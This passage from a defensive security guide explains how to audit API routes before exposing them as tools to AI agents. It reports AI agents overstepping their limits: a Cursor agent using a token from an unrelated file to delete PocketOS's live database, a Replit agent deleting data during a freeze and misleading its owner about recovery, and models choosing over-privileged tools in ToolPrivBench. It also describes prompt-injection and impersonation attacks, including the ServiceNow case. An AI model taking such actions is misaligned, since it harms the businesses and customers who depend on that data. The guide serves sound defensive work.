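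The API checks the key, which is allowed to issue refunds, and pays the refund. It would have refused the trainee's own login, but it doesn't check the trainee's permissions. The security guidance from the Model Context Protocol (2025) project warns that attackers can exploit servers that act as intermediaries in this way. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* explains that the protocol doesn't inherently give a server the identity of the user behind a request. A server can identify users by requiring each one to log in, but the developer has to build that.

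Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 tool servers and judged 2,846 of them (46%) insecure because the servers either never checked authorization or reused an earlier approval for later callers. They counted 2,554 as secure, so 737 apparently received no verdict, and without those the insecure share is 53%. The sample included servers designed to run locally, where reusing an approval matters only if somebody else can reach the server. It matters on a shared company server because other people are meant to have access.

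Broken object-level authorization is a failure to check whether the caller may access a particular record. OWASP ranks it first among API security risks. In the shop, customer 4182 might ask the website's chat agent about an order and mistype the number:

```http
GET /orders/7713
Authorization: Bearer <customer 4182's login>
```

The handler confirms that the customer has logged in but returns the order without checking that it belongs to them, so the customer can see a stranger's address. An attacker could do this deliberately, and a model could do it accidentally by writing the wrong order number.

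Broken function-level authorization is a failure to check whether the caller may perform this kind of operation at all. The Art of Service's *OWASP API Security Top 10* gives the example of a user who gains a higher role's powers by using a different method or path. The shop's trainee may view customers but not delete them. If the developer restricted deletion only by hiding the button, this request succeeds:

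```http
DELETE /customers/5120
Authorization: Bearer <trainee's login>
```

Replacing a shared key with each user's own login prevents the trainee's refund, because the API can then identify the caller. It doesn't stop the other two requests, which already carry the user's login and succeed because the handler lacks a check. An auditor who plans to rely on user logins therefore has to test whether one ordinary account can reach another's records, and whether a low-ranking account can use routes meant for managers. Tests with an administrator's key would reveal neither fault, because an administrator is allowed to do all of these things.

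### One route under different credentials

The same route can be acceptable in one tool server and unsafe in another. The table shows what `GET /orders/{id}` returns in four arrangements:

| Credential | Person using the agent | Orders the call can return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's login, and the handler checks ownership | Customer | Their own | Yes |
| Customer's login, with no ownership check | Customer | Anyone's | No |
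| Shared support key | Support worker who may view every order | Anyone's | Usually |
| Shared support key | Customer | Anyone's | No |

The support worker's case is only "usually" acceptable because a prompt injection in an order note could make the agent use the shared key to fetch other people's orders. Whether this matters depends on where the agent can send what it reads.

### The finished list

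The finished list has one row for each combination of route and credential, so a route that two tool servers call with different keys gets two rows. The method, path and handler come from the matched lists. To fill in the effect, reversibility and data returned, the auditor should read the handler and ask its owner, because a description may be years out of date. If nobody knows an answer, the auditor should write "unknown", because a later reader could take a blank cell to mean "none".

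| Column | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The HTTP method, with a separate row for each one the handler accepts | `DELETE` |
| Path | The full path, including any prefix | `/api/customers/{id}` |
| Handler | The function and its file | `delete_customer` in `customers.py` |
| Effect | Everything the call changes, including emails, payments and other systems | Deletes the customer and all their orders |
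| Reversibility | Who can undo it, how, and for how long | An engineer can restore the previous night's backup, for 30 days |
| Data returned | The fields in the reply, including in errors | The deleted record, with home address |
| Credential | The account, its role and who shares it, but never the secret itself | Shared support key with administrator role |
| Owner | The person or team that can answer questions about the route | Customer records team |

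## Kinds of routes that raise concern

A finished list can have hundreds of routes, most of them routine. Route names and HTTP methods help an auditor pick out the ones that could do serious damage, but they are misleading often enough that the auditor still has to read each route's handler.

### Five properties that names blur together

When a developer calls a route dangerous, they may mean any of several things. An administrative route manages users, permissions, credentials, settings or the running system. A destructive route deletes or overwrites something in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. An irreversible effect is one that nobody can undo, even if the route deletes nothing, as with a sent email. A costly route spends money or ties up a lot of computing capacity. A far-reaching route affects many records, people or systems in one call. The imaginary shop has routes with very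 different mixtures of these properties:

| Route | Administrative | Destructive | Irreversible | Costly | Far-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DELETE /cart/items/{id}` | No | No | No | No | No |
| `POST /orders/{id}/refund` | No | No | Often | Yes | No |
| `PUT /staff/{id}/role` | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the role is powerful |
| `PUT /products/{id}` | No | Yes, if it replaces the whole record | Only without a backup | No | No |
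| `POST /newsletter/send` | No | No | Yes | A little | Yes |
| `GET /reports/sales?years=10` | No | No | No | Yes, if the query is slow | No |

A route's HTTP method does not reliably show whether its effects can be undone. In an online shop's API, for example, the DELETE route removes a pair of socks from a basket, and the customer can put them back. The routes for adding socks to the basket and issuing refunds both use POST, but a refund pays out money that the recipient may refuse to return. An auditor who reviewed only DELETE routes would miss the refund route.

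The properties also need different precautions. A nightly backup can help restore a product record after a bad overwrite, but it can't undo the sending of a newsletter.

### Signs of each class

The table gives a sample route for each class, the signs that usually identify it, and a harmless route that shares some of those signs. Automatic checks also look for many of the words listed as signs.

| Class | Sample route | Usual signs | Harmless route with similar signs |
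|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, tokens and keys | `POST /api-keys` | "auth", "token", "key" or "password" in the path; a secret in the reply | `GET /auth/password-rules` |
| Users, roles and settings | `PUT /staff/{id}/role` | "users", "roles" or "settings"; a manager's permission in the security entry | `PATCH /me/settings/theme` |
| Internal and debugging | `GET /internal/config` | "internal", "debug" or "admin"; no entry in the API description | `GET /internal/health` |
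| Deletion and overwriting | `POST /products/import` | DELETE or PUT; "purge", "reset", "import" or "replace" | `POST /addresses/import/check` |
| Effects outside the system | `POST /orders/{id}/refund` | "refund", "email" or "publish"; a handler that calls another company's API | `POST /emails/preview` |
| Bulk export and personal data | `GET /customers/export` | "export" or "download"; no page limit; names and addresses in the reply | `GET /products/export` |
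| Raw queries, commands or web addresses | `POST /reports/query` | A free-text parameter called "query", "command" or "url" | `GET /products/search?query=mug` |

The last column may be wrong if a handler does more than its name suggests. The health route is harmless if it only replies "ok", but some health routes also list the databases and other systems the application depends on.

### Logins, tokens and keys

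A route that issues a credential can give someone access that outlasts the conversation. Suppose a developer asks an agent why the shop's stock feed has stopped, and the agent calls `POST /api-keys` to get a working key. The new key appears in the API's response, so it enters the model's context and probably the client's logs. If the agent also revokes the old key, it may cut off other programs that were using it. An injected instruction could make the agent create a key and send it to an attacker.

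In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that could start a password reset. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that locked-out users could ask the assistant to send a reset link to their email address. Because of a bug in separate code, the system didn't check that the address belonged to the account, so an attacker could supply a new address and receive the link. The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

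Threat researcher Ian Goldin, quoted in Krebs on Security, compares such assistants to human support staff whom a caller can talk into granting access. Meta, however, says the assistant worked as intended and blames the missing check. If Meta is right, a model better at spotting manipulation might not have helped much, because the request for a reset link was ordinary. For a route like this, the auditor should test what the handler does with an address that doesn't match the account.

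### Users, roles and settings

Routes that assign roles can cause mistakes that go unnoticed because everything appears to work. A manager might ask an agent to let a new colleague see the refund reports. If "administrator" is the only role that includes them, the model may assign it, giving the colleague access to much more than those reports. An attacker could use an injected instruction to give the same role to an account they already control. Routes that change settings can affect everyone at once. A wrong tax rate applies to every order until somebody notices, and changing the rate doesn't fix the orders already placed.

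Vendors have good reason to leave about 95% of authorization routes out of their tool servers. AI Engine, a plugin for the website software WordPress, did offer MCP tools that create users and change site options. Versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 did not properly check who was calling the tools, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025). Anyone with a subscriber account, the lowest level in WordPress, could use them to gain higher privileges.

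The developers fixed that fault, but a similar one appeared in version 3.4.9. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) describes how any valid OAuth token, again including a subscriber's, gave access to the administrator's tools. These vulnerability reports establish what a subscriber could have done, not how many sites were harmed. They do show that the safety of a tool such as `wp_create_user` depends heavily on its access check, which later changes to the login code can break.

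Researchers at AppOmni, a security company, have also used an agent to create an administrator account in ServiceNow, which large companies use to run IT support and other internal services. They found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee in ServiceNow's chat interface. ServiceNow supplied its customers with an example agent whose `Create the record` tool could add a record to any table, including the tables of users and their roles.

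In AppOmni's demonstration, the researcher impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, and the researcher approved each one. ServiceNow fixed the flaw in October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and removed the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) is the public record of the vulnerability.

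An auditor who searched this agent's tools for "user", "role" or "admin" would have missed `Create the record`. The approval step didn't help either, because the system accepted approval from the same impersonated account that had made the request.

### Internal and debugging routes

Developers write internal routes for themselves or for other programs in the company. They often omit the login check because only machines on the company's network can reach these routes. But a tool server may well run on that network, and a converter that reads the application's routes can then make an internal route available to everyone who uses the agent.

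An agent investigating a slow product page might call `POST /internal/cache/clear`, which would be reasonable on a developer's laptop. On the live site, the application would then have to rebuild every page from the database, which might slow the whole shop for customers. The greater worry with `GET /internal/config` is that an injected instruction could make the agent leak the response, which might include the database password.

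Some frameworks provide such routes themselves. Spring Boot has a set called Actuator, which an application can expose under `/actuator`. The route `/actuator/health` reports whether the application is working, while `/actuator/heapdump` returns a copy of its memory, which can contain passwords and customers' data. Both use GET and share a prefix, so a rule that treats everything under `/actuator` the same way will either expose the memory copy or block the health check.

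### Deletion and overwriting

Routes can delete data without using the DELETE method. Under the HTTP standard, a PUT request replaces the whole record. If a support worker asks an agent to correct a product's price and the model sends only the price, the handler may erase the description, photographs and stock count. `POST /products/import` could delete most of the catalogue if its handler removes every product missing from the uploaded file. An attacker might hide an instruction in a supplier's spreadsheet telling the agent to import a file with only one product in it.

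Some DELETE handlers only mark a record as deleted and keep it for a while, which developers call soft deletion. The handler also determines what other data is deleted along with the record. For example, deleting a customer may delete all of their orders.

An agent's account of whether a deletion is reversible may be wrong. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also appeared to mislead Lemkin about recovering the data, at first saying that a rollback would not work. In its October 2025 release notes, Replit announced that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, although customers then had to ask support staff to restore them. The auditor should look up such recovery terms in the provider's documentation and then try a restoration on test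 data.

### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident is unusually well documented because both the founder and the hosting company published accounts. They agree on which request caused the damage but disagree about how much the company could have done to limit the credential.

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent this request, shown here in shortened form:

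```http
POST /graphql/v2
Authorization: Bearer <token from the unrelated file>

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

GraphQL is a style of API in which requests typically go to a single path and the body specifies the operation. An operation that changes something is called a "mutation". A request that calls the `volumeDelete` mutation has the same method and path as a harmless one, and only the mutation's name shows that it deletes a volume.

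Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. The most recent backup Crane could still recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

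Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

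The deletion was destructive but reversible, though the customer had no way of knowing that for about two days. Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that a deletion through the API was permanent. The API documentation gave the same warning. An auditor who read it would have been right to record the operation as irreversible, because a customer can't plan around a backup that the provider doesn't promise to use.

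Some later retellings get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says that the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both say that it used a Railway token. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor, but Crane treats the two as separate vendors.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree mainly about permissions. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, plus OAuth for outside applications. He says this token had the widest scope, and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope clear. Railway's *Public API* documentation says that a project token works only in one environment of one project.

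Crane seems to be wrong about environments but closer to the truth about operations. A token for the staging environment presumably could not have deleted the live volume. A project token for the live environment might still have been able to, because the project setting limits where a token works, not what it can do there. In August 2026, a user in dimau's forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* said that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

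A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay in deleting volumes through the API. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, according to Abdelwahab.

The delay can cause confusion. Deletions on Railway were working, but volumes awaiting deletion still appeared in the list. A user, meirelon, kept repeating the command and then reported on Railway's forum in August 2026 that deletions weren't working (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent might do the same, or try something more drastic, unless the reply makes clear that the deletion is pending.

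Leaving `volumeDelete` off a tool list would not by itself have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used a credential it found. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's own MCP server uses a browser login and short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on disk, so it would not have left such a token behind. But the domain token would still have been in the file where the agent found it. An auditor therefore has to check which credentials the agent can read as well as which tools it has.

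It is less certain why the agent acted as it did. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it isn't a reliable record of what caused the action. But in July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 had also mistaken a live environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

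### GET routes that change something

In May 2005, web developers learned how much damage a GET route can do when Google released Web Accelerator. People installed it alongside their browser, and it fetched linked pages before anyone clicked, to make them open faster.

Users of Backpack, a web application from 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explained that the accelerator was following Backpack's "delete" links, which sent GET requests. Backpack asked users to confirm deletions, but the prompt used JavaScript that ran on a click, and the accelerator followed links without clicking. Password protection didn't prevent the deletions either, because the accelerator worked through the user's own browser and had the user's access.

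Some developers who tested the accelerator that day couldn't reproduce the problem. Others had losses of their own, including one whose company database lost important sales leads. 37signals added code to refuse the accelerator's requests.

Developers then argued over who was at fault. Sivonen (2005) said that the accelerator worked correctly and that the applications were broken. Google made a similar argument in a statement quoted in *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005), pointing out that the HTTP standard defined GET as safe. But the standard said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything besides retrieval. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) answered those who blamed the applications by citing another standard, which defines "SHOULD NOT" as allowing exceptions for good reasons. Many developers had thought that requiring a login was a good enough reason to make one. According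 to Google's statement, by October the accelerator was skipping encrypted pages and any link with a question mark in its address.

A converter or client that treats every GET route as read-only relies on the same assumption Google made. A model's input includes the tool's name, so the model is less likely than the accelerator to call something named `delete_page` by accident. The greater risk is a tool that changes data but has a name that suggests it only reads. In the shop, `GET /orders/next` might return the next order to pack and also assign it to the caller. An agent that called it five times to check how busy the warehouse was would take five orders out of the queue. A developer who commented on the Signal v. Noise post had built a similar system, in which opening a record for editing locked it against everyone else.

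An injected instruction can exploit a GET route that changes data if the client asks for approval only before calls it treats as writes. For example, the client may treat `GET /customers/{id}/close` as a lookup and run it without asking.

To find these routes, the auditor looks for verbs in GET paths, such as "close", "approve" or "unsubscribe", and for handlers that write to a database. Many harmless GET handlers also write something, such as a log entry or a count of page views, so the auditor asks whether anyone would mind if the request ran a hundred times. Someone may mind even when the route changes nothing, if each request is slow, as with the ten-year sales report.

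### Payments, messages and other effects outside the system

Restoring a backup can't undo a payment or message the shop has already sent. The most likely mistake with a refund is paying it twice. Suppose the agent sends `POST /orders/7731/refund` and the payment company pays, but the reply gets lost. The model receives an error and tries again. POST isn't idempotent, so the second request may pay the customer another £480. Some payment APIs guard against this by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request, but this works only if the tool server sends the same key both times.

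Customers have a motive to inject instructions that trigger refunds or payments. A note on an order might claim that a manager has already approved a refund, or ask for payment to a different account. An attacker can also use a message route to leak whatever the agent has read in the text of an email. A model might also mistakenly send an unfinished draft to the whole mailing list when someone only wanted a preview.

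A route's name is a poor sign of whether it has outside effects, because those effects are often secondary. For example, the handler for `PATCH /orders/{id}` might email the customer and book a courier whenever the status becomes "shipped", even though the route appears to change only the shop's own records. Correcting a wrongly entered status to "shipped" would then trigger both. The auditor has to check the handler and any background jobs it starts, which may run in another program. `POST /emails/preview`, by contrast, has a worrying method and name but only returns the email's text for display.

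### Bulk export and personal data

An agent can cause a data breach through a route that only reads data. If a support worker asks how many customers live in Leeds, the agent might call `GET /customers/export` and count the matching rows. The tool result then contains every customer's name and home address, which go to the company that runs the model and perhaps into the client application's stored conversations. The support worker sees only the count and has no reason to suspect that the agent retrieved the full customer list.

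An attacker who relies on an injected instruction needs a way to get the data out, which another tool may provide. On the shop's public website, the chat window is enough because the agent can print the addresses there.

The product export is harmless if it contains only what the public catalogue shows. If it also includes what the shop pays its suppliers, it reveals business secrets even though it contains no personal data. The auditor therefore has to check the fields in an actual response.

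Small routes can also leak personal data. Suppose `GET /reviews/{id}` returns the whole database record, including the reviewer's email address, but the website displays only a first name. A model calling the route as a tool would still receive the address. A list route can also serve as an export. `GET /customers?limit=100000` returns the same data as the export route if the handler accepts a limit that large. If it doesn't, an agent can still collect all the data by requesting one page after another.

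### Routes that accept queries, commands or addresses

For most routes, the developer decided in advance what a request could do. A general-purpose route leaves much of that to the caller. The shop's `POST /reports/query` accepts a statement in SQL, the language of most databases, and runs it. If somebody asks an agent to set the price of one mug to £20, the model might write:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 20
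```

The UPDATE statement lacks a condition that selects the mug, so every product in the shop now costs £20. A developer who meant the route for reports may not have expected it to receive an UPDATE. The database account's permissions determine whether the statement succeeds, so the auditor has to check them. A read-only account would have prevented this change, but it could still let an injected instruction read the customer table.

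Routes that run commands on a server are riskier still, because a command can read files, some of which may hold credentials. The PocketOS agent had that kind of access through its coding tool. A route such as `POST /maintenance/run`, with a free-text `command` parameter, would give the same access to an agent that otherwise had only the shop's tools.

Routes that accept web addresses are easier to overlook. `POST /products/{id}/image` might accept the address of a picture and fetch it. The request comes from the shop's server, which can reach pages on the company's internal network that outsiders can't open. An attacker could inject an instruction to submit the address of such a page, and the agent might receive its contents. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. Accidents can also do harm. `POST /webhooks` tells the shop where to send news of each order, so if a model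 mistypes the address, a stranger may receive customers' details until somebody notices.

A GraphQL API may have a single route, `POST /graphql`, for everything from reading a product name to deleting a volume, so the auditor should list each query and mutation as if it were a separate route. A tool that accepts any GraphQL text, rather than running one fixed query, can perform any operation its credential allows. For ServiceNow's `Create the record`, the equivalent step would have been to list the tables it could write to.

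The shop's product search also has a free-text parameter called `query`, but it is harmless if the handler only compares the text with product names. If the handler pastes the text into an SQL statement, a caller may be able to run their own queries.

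## Deciding whether to expose, narrow, gate or withhold a route

Once the auditor has a complete route list and has picked out the worrying routes, five questions settle most of the decisions. The order matters:

```text
1. Does the agent's task need this route?
     no                 -> withhold it and stop
2. Can somebody undo the effect before it does harm?
     no, or unknown     -> mark it "permanent"
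3. Can one call affect many records, people or systems?
     yes, or unknown    -> mark it "wide"
4. Does the credential allow more than the person using the agent may do?
     yes                -> change the credential, or withhold the route
5. Would a narrower tool do the job?
     yes                -> design it and ask questions 2 to 4 again

No mark -> expose      One mark -> gate      Both marks -> withhold
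```

The auditor first checks whether the task needs the route, because this is the easiest check. It doesn't require reading the handler, and on a large API this check alone can remove most of the routes. It does require a specific written description of the task. "Answer customers' questions about their orders" rules out the stock import route, while "help the support team" rules out almost nothing. A route that might be useful later doesn't count as needed, since a developer can add the tool then.

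An effect is reversible only if somebody will notice the mistake and can correct it in time. By this standard, the deletion of PocketOS's volume was not reversible for two days, even though Railway had a copy. Spending money counts as a permanent effect, and running a report slow enough to hold up the whole site counts as a wide one. For a route that only reads, the effect is disclosure. It counts as permanent if the agent could show the data to someone who isn't entitled to it, because disclosure can't be undone. This doesn't apply when a support worker looks up a customer they can already see in the dashboard.

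The credential question identifies cases like the trainee's refund. Requiring approval is a poor fix for these cases because the approver may be the person who lacks authority.

Narrowing comes last because the earlier answers show what to remove. Take `POST /orders/{id}/refund`, for an agent that helps support staff. Staff need to issue refunds, but nobody can reliably get the money back, so the effect is permanent. Each call affects only one order, but the caller can choose any amount. The shared key lets trainees issue refunds, so the developer switches to each worker's own login. A narrower tool could then refund one damaged item, at the price the customer paid, to the card they used. That refund is still permanent, so a person approves each one. The head of support might reasonably drop the approval for items under £20 and accept an occasional loss, but the decision belongs to whoever's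 budget covers the losses.

The five questions cover one route at a time, so the auditor also has to check the finished tool list as a whole. The Model Context Protocol blog uses programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In the shop, the order lookup supplies private data, the customers' notes are untrusted content, and an email tool can send the data out. Users routinely connect several tool servers in one session, so the tool that sends data out may be on somebody else's server. If the list allows this combination, the auditor should remove or gate at least one part of it.

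### Matching the remedy to the cause

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the fault that these questions look for. A system has it if a model's unexpected or manipulated output can cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces the fault to three causes and gives remedies for each:

| Cause | Example in the shop | Remedy | Questions that find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | An agent that answers order queries can import stock | Remove the tool or offer a narrower one | Need, narrower tool |
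| Excessive permissions | The order lookup uses an administrator's key | Use the user's own login, with as few permissions as the task allows | Credential |
| Excessive autonomy | Refunds go out without anyone seeing them | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Undoing, reach |

OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The plugin its developer chose can also send messages, so a malicious email could trick the model into forwarding private information to an attacker. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every draft. The read-only login would still prevent sending if a later version of the plugin added that function. The "send" rule depends on the user reading the drafts.

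A remedy won't fix a fault if it addresses the wrong cause. In the ServiceNow demonstration, for example, the agent could still write to any table despite the confirmations. OWASP also recommends logs and rate limits, but only to contain damage. A limit of ten refunds an hour won't stop a fraudulent refund, but it may give someone time to notice a pattern of fraud.

Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list to third on the 2026 list (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). OWASP (2026) tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for the new edition, so the rise probably reflects more than a change in practitioners' opinions.

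### Allowlists and denylists

A filter enforces the auditor's decisions, either in the converter or in front of the tool server. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, documents both kinds. If a filter allows only `get_weather` and `get_user`, it blocks all other tools and omits them from the tool list. A filter can instead block specific tools, such as `admin_delete` and `get_secret`, and expose everything else.

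Allowlists and denylists both go out of date. If someone forgets to add a route to an allowlist, a tool is missing and a user complains, but a route left off a denylist by mistake becomes an extra tool that probably nobody notices. Denylists of tool names are especially fragile because a rule that blocks `delete_customer` may not match `delete_customer_2`, the sort of name a converter produces when two names collide.

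FastMCP supports both approaches through an ordered list of rules called route maps. Each map can specify HTTP methods, a path pattern and a set of tags, along with what to do with a matching route, such as turning it into a tool or excluding it. FastMCP checks each route against the maps in order and applies the first one whose criteria all match. A default map after the developer's maps turns any remaining route into a tool.

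Suppose the shop's developer writes these maps, which follow the pattern of an example in FastMCP's documentation:

```python
route_maps = [
    RouteMap(methods=["GET"], pattern=r"^/reports/.*", mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
    RouteMap(pattern=r"^/admin/.*", mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE),
    RouteMap(tags={"internal"}, mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE),
]
```

Here is what happens to four routes:

| Route | Tags | First map that matches | Result |
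|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /reports/sales` | reports | Reports | Tool |
| `DELETE /admin/users/{id}` | admin | Admin paths | Excluded |
| `GET /reports/staff-pay` | reports, internal | Reports | Tool |
| `POST /staff/{id}/login-link` | staff | None, so the default applies | Tool |

A colleague added the login-link route a month after the developer wrote the maps. It returns a link that logs the caller in as another member of staff, and engineers use it when investigating complaints. It is an administrative route, but its path doesn't begin with `/admin/` and nobody tagged it "internal", so the default map makes it a tool. The pay report does have the "internal" tag, but it matches the reports map first.

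A map that lists several tags matches only routes that have all of them, so a developer who excludes `{"internal", "admin"}` in one map will still expose a route tagged only "admin".

An allowlist ends with a map that excludes everything:

```python
route_maps = [
    RouteMap(methods=["GET"], pattern=r"^/products/search$", mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
    RouteMap(methods=["GET"], pattern=r"^/orders/\{id\}$", mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
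    RouteMap(mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE),
]
```

The last map has no criteria, so it matches every remaining route and FastMCP never applies its default. The login-link route therefore stays out even if nobody has thought about it.

A broad pattern in an allowlist can still expose unintended routes. For example, allowing GET requests to `^/orders/.*` would admit `GET /orders/next`, which assigns an order to the caller. FastMCP can also run a function, `route_map_fn`, on every route after applying the route maps, and this function can turn an excluded route back into a tool. An auditor who has read only the maps should therefore compare the tools they expect with the deployed server's tool list.

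Progress' *Configure routes* describes a converter with a safer default. If the developer writes no route rules, it leaves out every route that doesn't use GET. But two of the documentation's examples show how easily a rule list can go wrong. One is meant to allow two POST endpoints but includes every POST route under `/orders/`, which in the shop would cover refunds. The other includes all paths in its first rule and excludes some DELETE routes in later ones. Progress applies the first matching rule, so those exclusions should never take effect.

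### Choosing by operation, tag or mark

tadata-org's *FastAPI-MCP* lets a developer include or exclude routes by operation identifier or by tag. If the developer combines an inclusion list of each kind, the converter exposes any route that matches either. An example in the project includes the operation `delete_item` and the tag "search", and gets the deletion as well as all the search routes. Somebody who expected the two lists to narrow each other might include `get_order` and the tag "orders", and so expose every route tagged "orders".

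An allowlist of operation identifiers is precise, but it is long for a large API. A list of tags is shorter, but developers usually choose tags to organise the documentation. A developer who tags a new refund route "orders" may not know that the tag also exposes the route to a model.

A third option is to put a mark on each approved route. OpenAPI permits extra fields whose names begin with `x-`, and FastMCP's `route_map_fn` has access to a route's additional OpenAPI metadata, so a developer could use it to exclude every route that lacks a mark like this one:

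```yaml
/orders/{id}:
  get:
    operationId: get_order
    x-agent-tool: [support]
```

The mark that exposes a route names a particular tool server, because a route that suits the support team's agent may not suit the public chat window. New routes start without a mark and are not exposed. If the framework generates the API description from code, the mark can sit beside the handler, where a reviewer sees both. The main weakness is that a developer who copies an old route to start a new one may copy its mark too. Marks spread over dozens of files are also harder to review than a single list, so it helps to have the build print them all together.

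None of these filters detects changes to a handler. If `GET /orders/{id}` later starts returning the customer's date of birth, it will still be an approved tool.

### The case for exposing more

There is a reasonable case for a broad tool list. Nobody can foresee every request, and people have to return to the dashboard when a tool is missing. A selected list also needs upkeep, while a converter can follow an API description that the company already maintains. Even Neon, which favours tools built around whole tasks, finds that reuse appealing. An agent without the right tool might also look for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents do this after a refusal.

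The upkeep argument is weaker than it looks because an MCP server is easier to change than an ordinary API. Other people have written code that depends on the ordinary API. According to a passage that Willison (2025) posted, models read the tool definitions afresh each time, so developers can keep changing an MCP server without breaking any promises. A team can therefore start with ten tools and add the eleventh when somebody needs it. It can log the requests that the agent couldn't fulfil to see which tool to add. Removing stray credentials, like the one in the PocketOS case, is the better protection against workarounds.

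Exposing many routes is easiest to defend when the credential has limited permissions, as when a Cloudflare customer grants only certain ones. With a powerful credential, exposing many routes means relying on the model to choose the least powerful tool that will do the job.

### How often models choose a stronger tool than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between tools with lower and higher privileges. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. In each scenario, the model gets a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. A higher-privilege tool might run as an administrator, skip a validation step or return more data than the task requires. Every tool can complete the task alone, so the model never needs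 the higher-privilege ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked this for each scenario.

The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The model then had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. A scenario counted as over-privileged use if the model called a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

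Of the eleven models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did this in fewer than 10% of scenarios, while Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did it in 64.9%. Six models exceeded 30%. In the results by type of risk, Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at about 2.6%. Most models were especially prone to using administrator access or bypassing safety checks, and least likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than the task required.

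Tool errors made over-privileged choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool than it needed in 53 scenarios, but in 48 of them it had first tried one weaker tool (13 scenarios) or two (35). Its first choice was over-privileged in only 5 scenarios, less than 1% of the total. The overall rates describe agents whose tools keep failing, and an agent whose tools work would presumably choose over-privileged tools less often.

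When Yang and colleagues told models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating, over-privileged use fell, but the effect faded as failures added up. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged use either. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privilege lowered Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use to 27.0%.

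The scenarios were simulations with a few interchangeable tools, and real tool lists are longer and messier. Newer models than these eleven are now in use, and the spread of results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model. But similar lapses have happened in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two from inside the company. In one, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked both actions.

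Where a weaker tool is enough, an auditor can withhold the stronger one rather than rely on the model to choose between them. If the agent needs both, the weaker tool's error messages matter, because a model may have less reason to switch to the stronger one after reading "Temporary fault, try again in a minute" than after an unexplained failure.

### Ways to narrow a route

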